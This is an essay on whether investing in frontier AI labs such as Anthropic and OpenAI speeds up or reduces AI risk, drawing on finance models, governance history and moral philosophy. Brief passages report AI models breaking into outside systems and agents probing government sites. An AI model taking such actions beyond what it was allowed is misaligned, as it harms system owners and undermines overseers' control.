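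Buying existing shares can still help a company indirectly by lowering its cost of capital, the return investors require to provide money. Suppose investors expect a share to earn $10 a year indefinitely. If buying pushes its price from $100 to $125, the return they accept falls from 10% to 8%. A data centre that costs $1 billion and earns $90 million a year returns 9%, so it is worth building if investors require 8% but not if they require 10%.

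A higher share price also lets the company raise the same money by selling a smaller stake. To raise $10 billion, it must issue 100 million shares at $100 but only 80 million at $125. It also needs fewer shares to pay engineers or buy another business. Lenders may offer it better terms too, since a company with valuable shares can more easily raise money to repay them.

For any of this to happen, the purchase has to raise the share price, and the price has to stay higher until the company makes use of it. Suppose that buying 1% of a company's shares raises the price by 1% for a year, and that during the year the company issues new shares equal to 8% of its total. A $300,000 purchase would then bring the company about $24,000. If the price rose for only a month, the gain would be about $2,000. Large investors with their own view of what the shares are worth may sell as soon as a small buyer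 pushes the price up, in which case the company gains almost nothing.

### The $300,000 estimate

A discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI risk, contains a well-known attempt to work this out for Microsoft. In *Ethical AI investments?*, one person had sold shares in Microsoft and three other technology companies because they did not want to invest in the end of humanity. Another participant estimated that selling $300,000 of Microsoft shares might lower the company's spending on AI by about $500. The estimate relies on these assumptions:

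1. Microsoft's shares cost $300 and it can borrow at 2%. If the price fell by $200, lenders would charge 4%, and smaller falls would have proportionate effects. A fall of one cent would therefore add 0.0001 percentage points.
2. Microsoft owes $60 billion, so a fall of one cent that lasted a year would cost it $60,000 in interest.
3. Selling $300,000 of shares lowers the price by one cent for one month, which costs Microsoft $5,000.
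4. Microsoft spends $50 billion a year, including $5 billion on AI, and would cut everything in proportion. AI therefore loses a tenth of the $5,000, or $500.
5. The effects on share issues, pay and acquisitions are zero. Microsoft was buying back more shares than it issued, so a lower price might even have saved it money.

The participant admitted that the margin of error was larger than the answer and thought that one cent for one month was probably far too much, which seems right. At $300 a share, Microsoft was worth about $2.2 trillion, so if selling 1% of its shares lowered the price by 1%, a $300,000 sale would lower it by about 0.004 cents. On that assumption, the $500 shrinks to about $2. But the fourth assumption may be too low. A reply pointed out that Microsoft might spend most of an extra dollar on AI even though AI takes up only a small part of its budget, which could make the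 effect up to ten times larger.

The discussion also contains an argument that a share sale should not cost Microsoft more than the value of the shares sold. If each $1,000 of share purchases made Microsoft more than $1,000 richer, it could profit by buying its own shares, and would keep doing so until the effect shrank. The limit for a $300,000 sale is therefore $300,000, which is 600 times the $500 estimate.

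All of this is an informal guess about a company with plenty of cash. Its fifth assumption would be wrong for a lab selling many new shares.

### What happens when many investors refuse

One sale may do almost nothing while a large boycott does a good deal. Economists have studied this through divestment, in which investors sell or refuse to hold the shares of companies they object to. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen (2021), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, used a model of the stock market to estimate how far divestment raises a company's cost of capital. When some investors refuse its shares, the others have to hold more of them than they otherwise would, and they want a higher return for the extra risk. A simple model of this kind gives:

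rise in required return = k × D × (1 − ρ²) × e / (1 − e)

Here e is the fraction of all invested wealth that joins the boycott, and D is the fraction of the stock market's value that is in the targeted companies. The correlation ρ measures how closely their shares move with the rest of the market. If it is high, other shares are good substitutes, so the boycott has little effect. The number k is the extra return over a safe asset that investors would want if they held only the targeted shares.

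Berk and van Binsbergen estimated that the amount of ethical investment in the United States at the time changed companies' cost of capital by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. They calculated that ethical investors would need more than 80% of all wealth to change it by one percentage point. They also could not detect a change in the cost of capital of companies that entered or left a leading index of socially responsible firms.

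The same formula suggests that boycotting a listed lab would also have little effect. If investors with 10% of all wealth refused to hold shares in a lab that made up 2% of the market, and ρ was 0.5 and k was 20%, the lab's cost of capital would rise by about 0.03 percentage points. On $100 billion of capital, that is about $33 million a year.

But the model assumes a market with many willing buyers, and an early private round has few. Only a dozen investors may know a young lab well enough to back it. If four of them refuse, the lab may have to raise less, or may not be able to raise the money at all. Established companies can also pay for much of their investment from profits, so they can often carry on when new capital becomes more expensive, but a young lab without revenue has no profits to draw on.

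In *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (2022), Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue studied how companies' emissions change when capital becomes more expensive or cheaper. They used data on more than 3,000 large companies from 2002 to 2020 and sorted them into five groups by greenhouse gas emissions per dollar of revenue. The average company in the dirtiest group emitted 261 times as much as the average one in the cleanest. Dirty companies became dirtier when financing became more expensive, while clean companies improved very little when it became cheaper. A likely reason the dirty companies got worse is that a company short of money keeps running its old equipment, which earns cash now, instead of paying for cleaner equipment that would earn a return only years later.

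A lab short of money might similarly rush out products and put off safety research that brings in no revenue. But a steel company can keep polluting with a furnace it already owns, whereas a lab has to spend billions in advance to train a more dangerous model, and expensive capital might stop that spending. Hartzmark and Shue's findings are therefore a reason to doubt that withholding money from a company always makes it less harmful, but they are not good evidence that withholding it from a lab would backfire.

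### How much a lab needs investors

Anthropic's reported loss overstates its need for cash. It reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but about $94.3 billion of this was an accounting charge that used no cash, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The charge came mostly from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When Anthropic's value rose, the notes became worth more to the lenders, and accounting rules required the company to record the increase as a loss.

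Its operating loss, which excludes this charge, was about $1.26 billion for the same period, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). The company made an operating profit in the second quarter but lost $567 million in the third. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) quotes the company as blaming the loss mainly on the high price of computing power rented at short notice and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

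Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company has spent very little of its investors' money. At the end of June it still held about $131 billion of the $141.1 billion it had raised, and its cash flow in the first half of the year was positive, so it was not using up its cash when it sought more from the public.

Anthropic does have enormous bills to come. Observer reports that by 10 November it had committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) puts the total eight days earlier at $895.4 billion, not counting another $150 billion to $175 billion the company might pay under agreements without fixed amounts.

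CNN Chile puts the part due before the end of 2030 at about $447.5 billion. A rough calculation shows how much the offering matters to paying it:

- Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.
- The public offering and private placement brought in $117.6 billion before fees.
- If revenue and other costs stayed at their third-quarter levels, about $11.3 billion a quarter would be left for computing once the non-cash donation charge is set aside. That comes to $192 billion by the end of 2030.

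These add up to about $441 billion, which nearly covers the bills. Without the offering, Anthropic would be about $124 billion short. But if revenue and other costs both doubled, sales would provide about $384 billion for computing, and the company could pay its bills without any of the new money. The calculation leaves out taxes, interest and contracts that Anthropic has yet to sign, but it suggests that investors' money matters a great deal if growth stalls and much less if it continues.

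Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Amodei himself described this danger early this year, saying that a company that bought computing power for tenfold annual growth could go bankrupt if it grew only fivefold. Money that a lab never spends can therefore change its behaviour, because with $250 billion in reserve it can sign contracts that would have been reckless with $130 billion.

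### Would somebody else have paid?

People who invest in labs often say that the lab would have got the money anyway. For a small buyer in Anthropic's offering, this is very plausible. Demand was so strong that buyers paid 34% more than the offer price in the first trade the next day. If someone who ordered 100 shares for $8,300 had stayed away, the banks would almost certainly have sold those shares to another investor at the same price. In that case, the purchase added nothing to Anthropic's funds.

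Fear of catastrophe doesn't seem to have deterred many such buyers. *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026) quotes an analyst at the rating agency S&P who answered "No" when asked whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the danger might even help the labs, because companies and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves.

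In the LessWrong discussion, one reader objected that a small chance of making a difference does not mean a small effect on average. Suppose an offering grew by a million shares each time orders reached another million. An order for 100 shares would have a one in 10,000 chance of triggering an increase, so on average it would add 100 shares. The objection is sound in principle, but it holds only if the size of the offering follows orders closely. A company with far more orders than shares is more likely to base the size on how much money it wants.

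Replacement can also be partial. If a pension fund withdrew a $10 billion order, the banks might find other buyers for $9 billion at the same price, and the company would sell fewer shares or accept less for them. The fund's order would then have added $1 billion to the lab's money, not $10 billion. Even full replacement can have side effects, because the investor whom the fund pushed out has to put the money somewhere else, which could be an unrelated business or a rival lab such as OpenAI.

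An investor is easiest to replace when a funding round is small compared with the money available. A lab that wants $10 million and has 20 eager backers can easily do without one of them, but a lab that wants $100 billion may need nearly everyone who is willing, in which case losing any large investor matters. Even so, Anthropic can draw up to $77 billion in convertible notes from Amazon, Broadcom and Google, Hindustan Times reports, and lenders have put up tens of billions more to buy chips that the company will rent. Several of these backers sell Anthropic chips or computing power, so part of what they invest comes back to them as revenue, which gives them a reason to replace an ordinary shareholder who drops out.

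But if a crash frightened most buyers away just as Anthropic's growth stalled, the few who stayed would be much harder to replace than those who bought in November. "Somebody else would have paid" is also a weaker defence for the people who funded Anthropic in 2021, because hardly anyone then expected it to be worth more than a trillion dollars five years later. We can't know whether others would have invested in their place.

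### What would the extra money pay for?

If an investment does leave a lab with more money than it would otherwise have had, most of the extra money would probably go towards better models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal work, and at most 27% to serving customers. Some of that research concerns safety, but Anthropic does not publish how much. The company also says that customers want more computing power than it has, so some of the extra money might go to serving them.

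Whether an investment speeds up the field depends on where the lab's extra chips come from. Suppose manufacturers can deliver only a million advanced chips this year, whatever the price. If new capital lets Anthropic buy 10,000 more, other companies get 10,000 fewer, so work moves between labs and the total barely changes. Over several years, however, higher prices encourage manufacturers to build more factories, which gives the whole field more chips and can speed up progress.

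When an investment lets one lab buy chips that another would have used, the effect on risk depends partly on which lab loses them. Suppose two labs are equally likely to build the first superintelligence, with a 10% risk of catastrophe if the careful one does and 20% if its rival does. The overall risk is 15%. If a very large investment raises the careful lab's chance of being first to 52%, the risk falls to 14.8%. But the investment might also bring the date forward and leave both labs less time for safety work. If this adds 0.1 percentage points to each lab's risk, the total is 14.9% and the investment still helps. If it adds 0.3 points, the total is 15.1% and the investment does harm. Nobody can measure these effects precisely enough to tell the two cases apart, so an investor may not know whether the money raises or lowers the risk, or by how much.

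Even when an investor's money goes to safety research, its effect is uncertain. A method for making models more obedient can prevent accidents, but it can also make the models more useful and attract customers whose payments fund the next round of training. Similarly, a larger cash reserve might let a lab delay a release for six months without running out of money, or order the computers for a larger model six months earlier.

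The effect of withholding money is just as hard to judge. Tom's Hardware found that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum sums whether or not it uses their computers, and can leave these contracts only in narrow circumstances. But after the first months of 2027 it can cancel its SpaceXAI deal, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice. If money ran short, the company would have to start with the costs it could still cut. Cancelling the SpaceXAI deal would slow its training, which is what its critics want. Dismissing safety researchers would save far less, and fewer people would then check the models the company kept training on the computers it still had to pay for.

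## Can financing a lab reduce the danger?

Some of the first funders of frontier labs were among the people most afraid of what the labs might build. They hoped their money would replace money from investors who ignored the danger, buy influence over a lab, help the most careful lab keep up with its rivals, or earn profits to spend on safety work. Enough time has passed to compare the results of their early investments with those hopes.

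### Displacing money that doesn't care

Jaan Tallinn was an early backer of DeepMind and led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* quotes him in 2023 as saying he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". Suppose a new lab will raise $100 million whoever provides it. Venture capitalists who need a large profit within ten years may press the founders to release products early. An investor who would rather lose the whole investment than see a dangerous release leaves them free to wait. Since the lab has $100 million either way, the worried investor improves its incentives without speeding it up.

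This works only if the size of the round is fixed. If the worried investor adds $50 million to the $50 million the lab would have raised from venture capitalists anyway, the lab can train larger models and the venture capitalists are still investors. The argument therefore requires that other investors were ready to invest the same money, and Tallinn thinks they were. In a 2025 online discussion, he wrote that Anthropic's founders could have raised the same amount elsewhere just as easily, perhaps on better terms. He thought they had not wanted the profit motive of venture capital to play a big part in their early strategy.

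A critic replied that Anthropic might have struggled if everyone worried about AI had refused to support it, since it also relied on them for staff. Tallinn conceded that sympathetic investors might have helped the company recruit at first, but he wasn't sure. If they did, his money may have strengthened the lab even though somebody else would have supplied the same sum.

Any effect that displacing other investors had in 2021 did not last. Tallinn's round raised $124 million, less than a tenth of 1% of the $141.1 billion Anthropic had raised by the middle of 2026. Seven technology companies bought the shares in November's private placement. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), five of them already sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners, so they earn more when it trains more. A worried investor can displace such companies only while the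 rounds are small enough to afford.

### A seat on OpenAI's board

In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, awarded OpenAI $30 million over three years. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. In its explanation of the grant, Open Philanthropy said it expected more benefit from this partnership than from the money.

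The gift was a reasonable bet. OpenAI was then a non-profit with no shareholders, and its directors could dismiss its chief executive. For $10 million a year, a funder who feared AI got one of a handful of votes on a leading lab's board. Because the money was a gift, the funder received no shares or claim on later profits.

Karnofsky was still a director in 2019, when OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in it, over 30 times the grant. He left the board in 2021. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Altman returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). Most of the directors who had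 removed him then left the board.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make employees stay or investors keep paying. More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft. A funder who buys a board seat should therefore ask who else could leave if the board made an unpopular decision. The directors' stated complaint was about Altman's honesty, so the episode did not directly test whether a board can stop a dangerous model. It also doesn't show what Karnofsky or Toner achieved in private, since a director can talk a chief executive out of a bad idea without anyone outside hearing of it.

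### Seats at DeepMind and Anthropic

Tallinn also sat on DeepMind's board, but his influence there ended in 2014, when Google bought the company and its investors no longer had shares to vote. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking Google for more independence, and Google turned them down, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021).

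Investors in Anthropic's first round had a representative on its board. Tallinn argued for Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy grant-maker who had earlier run a research institute devoted to AI risk, because he wanted someone who shared his worries. Muehlhauser also represented Moskovitz, who had invested in the same round. Vox reported in 2023 that the seat would later pass to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic had created to protect its public purpose.

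By October 2026 Muehlhauser was no longer a director. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists Yasmin Razavi, a venture capitalist who led a later funding round, as the only director elected by outside investors. The investors who cared most about the danger gave up their seat to the Trust, and later investors kept theirs until the public offering.

Tallinn was disappointed long before that. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause new research for six months. Anthropic and other labs he had funded did not sign. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company had a policy of not signing petitions. "Plan A failed," Tallinn told Semafor, complaining that people at the labs were worried in private but avoided public steps to address the problem. He still considered Anthropic much more safety-conscious than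 any other lab he had seen, and believed it had delayed releasing Claude for safety reasons. But he wasn't sure that Anthropic, or anyone, should be building such systems.

Tallinn led the company's first funding round and helped choose a director, but he could not get it to support a pause publicly, so someone with 100 shares can expect much less influence. Declining to sign a letter is weak evidence that a lab ignores its investors, though, since it might listen to them on other matters.

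### Voting instead of selling

Small shareholders can still vote, and there is a serious economic argument that voting does more good than selling. In *Exit versus Voice*, Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales (2022) modelled investors who care at least a little about the harm companies do to others. Suppose a company could spend $40 million to prevent $100 million of harm to outsiders. A shareholder who owns a millionth of the company would lose $40, while everyone else, including the other shareholders, would gain a net $60 million. Even if she values a dollar for someone else only as much as a tenth of a cent for herself, that gain is worth $60,000 to her, so she votes to prevent the harm.

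If an investor sells her shares instead of voting them, somebody with fewer scruples can buy them and the company can carry on as before. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales conclude that voting leads to the best outcome for society if most investors are even slightly socially responsible and hold shares in many companies, while selling does so only if all investors care a good deal about society. When most investors are purely selfish, selling works better than voting, although neither usually produces the best outcome.

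For this to work at a lab, shareholders would have to agree that a cautious policy prevents more harm than it causes, and their votes would have to decide the matter. Many investors doubt that there is any danger of catastrophe. Even if every public shareholder of Anthropic voted for a pause, its seven founders could defeat it, because a single special share gives them 50.1% of the vote on general matters. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, also hold just over half of the votes, so its other shareholders are in much the same position.

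This arrangement also protects Anthropic from shareholders who want it to hurry. By Zinner's account, Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google owns 13.4%, but their shares carry no general vote. Shareholders can still apply pressure in other ways, such as selling until the price falls, and suppliers have contractual rights. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, thinks the real limit on the company's public spirit is its need for money. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, reports her view that the founders and the Trust hold the power, so other people can only decide whether to trust them to weigh society's interests properly.

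### What the Trust can do

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to make such trust reasonable. It has places for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the Trust holds a special class of shares that carries no claim on profits but lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. Since the offering, it has chosen four of the seven directors. The other three are elected by the general vote, which the founders control.

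The trustees cannot order a pause. If they thought a new model too dangerous to release, they would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them. Those directors would then have to delay the model or dismiss the chief executive, and the staff would have to accept the decision. OpenAI's board failed at the last step. Tangermann quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who told The Verge that he does not have "strong hopes" for the Trust, partly because it has no authority over daily decisions. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes this limit as deliberate, because the company wants the Trust to concentrate on long-range issues, such as whether the company's leaders have good reasons to check new models for catastrophic risks.

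The Trust's majority can also be weaker than it looks. According to loops, one of its four board seats was empty in October 2026, so it had chosen only three of the six sitting directors. If those three had wanted to delay a model and the other three had not, Amodei could have decided the matter, because the chief executive could break a tie. Zinner adds that one of the four seats now requires an additional approval.

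Founders and shareholders can even abolish the Trust. When Anthropic introduced it in 2023, very large majorities of shareholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent. Since the offering, NPR reports, dissolving it has required the agreement of all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders, so any one founder could block it. But Roberto Tallarita, the Harvard law professor, worries that the founders and employees could unite against the trustees in a dispute over delaying a model. Each founder has a stake worth more than $20 billion, and the employees together hold about $232 billion in shares and similar rights, so a delay that lowered the share price could make all of them poorer.

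Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the company's prospectus, thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The directors it had chosen by October included Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. They know how to oversee a large company, which matters, but they would have to rely on others to tell them whether a model was scheming. Public shareholders have no say in who the trustees are. Buying Anthropic's shares gives the lab's safeguards a chance to work with more money, but it does not strengthen them.

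### Backing the most careful lab

An investor with no influence might still do good by backing a lab that is already careful. Anthropic's founders say they left OpenAI because they wanted a company that put safety first. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Vox that a lack of experiments on the most advanced models was holding back safety research, and only well-funded companies can build those models. A careful lab near the front of the field can also show rivals that precautions are compatible with commercial success, and if it has enough money, it can afford to delay a release.

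Tallinn saw the weakness in this argument when he invested. He told Semafor that he was of two minds, since Anthropic would focus on safety but might also add to the competition and speed up development. Whether the benefit to safety outweighs the added competition depends on how much more careful the new lab is than the others and whether it stays that way.

In the earlier example, two labs were equally likely to build the first superintelligence. The risk of catastrophe was 10% if the careful lab got there first and 20% if its rival did, or 15% overall. If keeping up with the rival forces the careful lab to cut corners until its own risk is 18%, the overall risk rises to 19%. That is still lower than the rival's 20%. But without a competitor close behind, the rival might have taken more time and run a risk of only 17%, in which case founding the careful lab raised the overall risk from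 17% to 19%.

Anthropic's record gives some idea of which case is closer to the truth. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous models, the company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It removed the pledge in February 2026. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

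The example above offers some support for the new rule, since the risk would rise from 15% to 20% if the careful lab stopped while its rival continued. But a lab can always find a rival close behind it, and if every lab followed this rule, none of them would pause in a close race, when the temptation to skip safety work is strongest. People who invested because of the original pledge also learned that the company could withdraw it whenever keeping it became too expensive.

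Yet later that year, after disclosing that its models had broken into outside systems, Anthropic halted external tests of their hacking skills and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators working inside the labs, agreement across the industry on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman soon promised that OpenAI would do the same, which is the kind of imitation Anthropic's supporters had hoped for.

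These actions are better evidence of care than a statement of values, because they took time and gave outsiders access. But the pauses were short and covered only part of Anthropic's work, and OpenAI, its main rival, also paused some of its training that August. We therefore don't know whether Anthropic would accept a long delay that gave OpenAI the lead, and its policy allows it to refuse. Mowshowitz similarly concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. He also reads the company as claiming that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. On the first day of trading, Amodei promised to wait until the company was confident that its models were safe. He made no exception for competition, which is hard to reconcile with the policy.

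The argument also requires the other labs to be less careful, and in 2026 the difference was harder to see. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until the end of the month, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it stopped training its most capable models until it was confident that it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). Those pauses went further than Anthropic's, but they also followed more serious failures, including the attack on Hugging Face, so they don't show that OpenAI is the safer lab. They do make it less plausible that moving money from one lab to the other would halve the risk.

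Anthropic's own research speed is another reason for doubt. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving almost twice as fast as before, mostly because the company used AI in its research. This suggests that Anthropic is doing a good deal to set the pace of AI development. A careful lab could justify this if it used its lead to slow down at the critical moment, but investors would have to trust it to do so.

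### Earning money for safety work

Someone who doubts all of this might still invest in AI and spend the profits on making it safer. In 2025, Tallinn described his policy in roughly these terms. He argued that the labs would have found the money anyway, that he gives more when he is richer, and that his donations are most needed if AI advances quickly. AI shares should also do best in that case.

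This last point is called mission hedging. Brigitte Roth Tran (2017), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, asked what a charitable foundation should do about shares in companies whose activities it opposes. It could sell them, let its investment managers ignore its mission, or buy more. A foundation that fights pollution, for example, might own shares in a polluting company so that it has more money when the company expands and there is more pollution to fight. Roth Tran showed that buying more can be the best choice if the shares pay well when the harm is worst, and if a dollar of grants does more good at such times.

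The same reasoning applies to an AI lab. Suppose that fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. A dollar of AI shares grows to $2.50 if progress is fast and shrinks to $0.50 if it is slow, while a dollar in an index fund becomes $1.50 either way. A dollar spent on safety does four units of good if progress is fast, because the danger is greater, and one unit if it is slow. The expected good from each dollar invested is:

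AI shares: ½ × 2.5 × 4 + ½ × 0.5 × 1 = 5.25

Index fund: ½ × 1.5 × 4 + ½ × 1.5 × 1 = 3.75

The two investments earn the same on average, but the shares do 1.5 units more good per dollar invested because they pay out mostly when money is most useful. They are the better choice only if holding them does less than 1.5 units of harm per dollar.

How much harm an investment does depends on whether the money reaches the lab. In the rough LessWrong estimate for Microsoft, $300,000 of existing shares changed the company's AI spending by about $500, or a sixth of a cent per dollar. At that rate, each dollar of AI spending would have to do about 900 units of harm to cancel the advantage of owning the shares. If a young lab receives the whole dollar and nobody else would have supplied it, 1.5 units is enough. Mission hedging is therefore a much better argument for buying Alphabet shares on the stock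 exchange than for founding a new lab.

The example also assumes that a dollar spent on safety does four times as much good when progress is fast. If it did the same good in both cases, the shares would have no advantage, and any harm they did would make them worse than the index fund. If progress were so fast that there was little time to use the money, and a dollar did only half a unit of good, the index fund would be better even if the shares did no harm.

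Extra money could be less valuable in a fast world because of how many other donors already own AI shares. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion, so the founders' pledges alone come to over $112 billion. By comparison, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn does about half of his giving, granted about $41 million in 2024.

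Much of the new money may go to causes other than AI safety, and some of the pledges may never be paid. But if even 1% of the founders' pledges went to safety work, that would be more than $1 billion. If AI booms, another donor with AI shares would be adding to funding that is already plentiful. If AI crashes, these donors would all lose money at once and safety groups might have to lay off staff, so a dollar from someone who had invested in something else could do unusual good. The more a field's funding comes from AI wealth, the weaker the case for a new donor to hedge by holding AI shares.

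### Profits that come late or go elsewhere

Investors can't spend the gains on their shares until they sell them. For most of Anthropic's history, its backers could not easily sell, because its shares did not trade on an exchange. Tallinn acknowledged in 2025 that this was a big constraint on his giving, and that his policy would not work well if superintelligence came very soon. In the example, some of the profit in the fast world might arrive too late to be useful. The AI shares then do more good than the index fund only if at least 70% of the money arrives in time. If only half arrives in time, the AI shares do 2.75 units of good, against 3.75 for the index fund.

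The public offering has made this problem smaller. Employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day of trading. Some of the wealth had already started to move, since Anthropic's third-quarter accounts included a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations. But research groups have to find and train people before a large gift can produce results, so $10 million that arrives three years before a superintelligence could achieve far more than the same amount three months before. Selling shares also gives up any votes they carried, so an investor can't use the same shares for both influence and donations.

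Moskovitz's investment has probably turned out well by this standard. By 2025 his Anthropic stake was reportedly worth more than $500 million, and he had moved it into a non-profit vehicle so that the gains would go to charity. He and Tuna were already among the largest funders of AI safety, so some of the money will likely pay for such work.

The largest early investment from someone who professed to care about AI risk came in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, paid $500 million for shares in Anthropic. Bankman-Fried had said he would give away most of his fortune, and his charitable fund was making grants for AI safety. The shares had no votes, so they could reduce the danger only by earning money for such grants or by strengthening Anthropic. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. In 2024 the administrators of the bankrupt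 exchange sold the shares for about $1.3 billion. The proceeds went to FTX's creditors, so the investment funded Anthropic but earned no money for grants.

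## Can financing a lab be wrong even if it changes little?

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagines a chemist called George in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. George has a new doctorate, poor health and small children, and he can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the laboratory will stay open and the job will go to another chemist, who has no scruples and would probably pursue the research with more zeal.

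If only consequences matter, George should take the job, since his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive later. Williams doubted that this was the right answer. He thought people are specially responsible for what they do, rather than for what others will do if they refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* describes much of his work as an attempt to stop moral theory from alienating people from their deepest values. George's opposition to these weapons is one of those values, but a calculation of consequences treats it as one more preference to outweigh.

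Tallinn was in a similar position to George's when he backed Anthropic, hoping to displace investors who don't care about safety. Investing is easier to defend than George's job in two ways. George would make weapons himself, while an investor pays for work that other people plan and carry out. The weapons laboratory also exists to find ways of killing people, whereas a frontier lab would regard a catastrophe as a failure. But investing is harder to defend in three other ways. Hardship is a weaker excuse, because an investor who turns down a lab can put the money into something else, while George needs the job. George is sure to keep the keener chemist out, because there is only one job, but an investor displaces a careless backer only if the lab is raising a fixed sum. And George could work slowly once he was hired, while a worried investor's money buys as much computing power as anyone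 else's.

Williams's argument explains why George may refuse the job better than it explains why anyone must. A chemist with no objection to the weapons would lose no integrity by taking the job, though the weapons would be just as deadly. Critics who think financing a lab is wrong need an argument that also considers the people the lab endangers.

### Many people, each doing very little

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagined a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. At first each torturer has one victim and turns a dial a thousand times. The victim can't feel the difference any single turn makes, but together the turns cause severe pain. Then the torturers change their method, and each presses a button that turns every victim's dial once. The victims suffer as much as before, yet no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concluded that each torturer still acts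 wrongly, because an act can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together cause harm.

Thousands of investors could be in the same position if their combined money paid for a model that killed people. The comparison is less exact for Anthropic's offering, because other buyers were waiting for the same shares. The investors' refusal would have made a difference only if those waiting had refused too. Anyone who applies Parfit's principle here has to explain why the people who bought shares are to blame and those who were waiting to buy them are not.

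Other philosophers, including Shelly Kagan, think that ordinary reasoning about consequences can handle such cases. If many small acts together cause a harm, some of them must make a difference along the way, so each has a small chance of causing a large harm. When the harm is extinction, even a tiny chance matters. Suppose that an extra $1 trillion for the labs would raise the chance of extinction by one percentage point and that every dollar adds equally to the risk. An extra $10,000 would then kill 0.8 people on average. In the rough estimate for Microsoft shares, each dollar changed AI spending by only about a sixth of a cent. Even at that rate, a $10,000 purchase would kill 0.0013 people on average. That is as bad as exposing one person to a 1 in 750 risk of death, which few people would do to a stranger for a slightly better return on their savings.

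But the same calculation can favour investing. If the extra $1 trillion went to a careful lab and lowered the risk by one percentage point, $10,000 of it would save 0.8 people on average. A small effect can therefore matter a great deal, but investors can't use this argument to decide unless they can tell whether their money raises or lowers the risk.

Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people can be responsible for a harm without making any difference to it. One of his examples is the firebombing of Dresden in 1945, in which about a thousand planes took part. The city would have burned even if any one crew had not taken part, but every crew intentionally did its part in burning it, and Kutz holds each member accountable for that. On this view, it matters whether investors mean to take part in what the lab does. Someone who joins the first funding round because she wants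 the company to build a superintelligence is doing her part in building one, while a trader who buys shares and sells them two hours later is hardly taking part in the lab's work.

Some philosophers would consider the trader complicit too, since managers run a company on behalf of its shareholders, however briefly they own it. They are less inclined to blame people who only lend a company money. The report behind the ethical guidelines of Norway's state pension fund suggested that complicity might depend on whether an investor holds shares or bonds. Anthropic's convertible notes fall between the two.

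### Degrees of complicity

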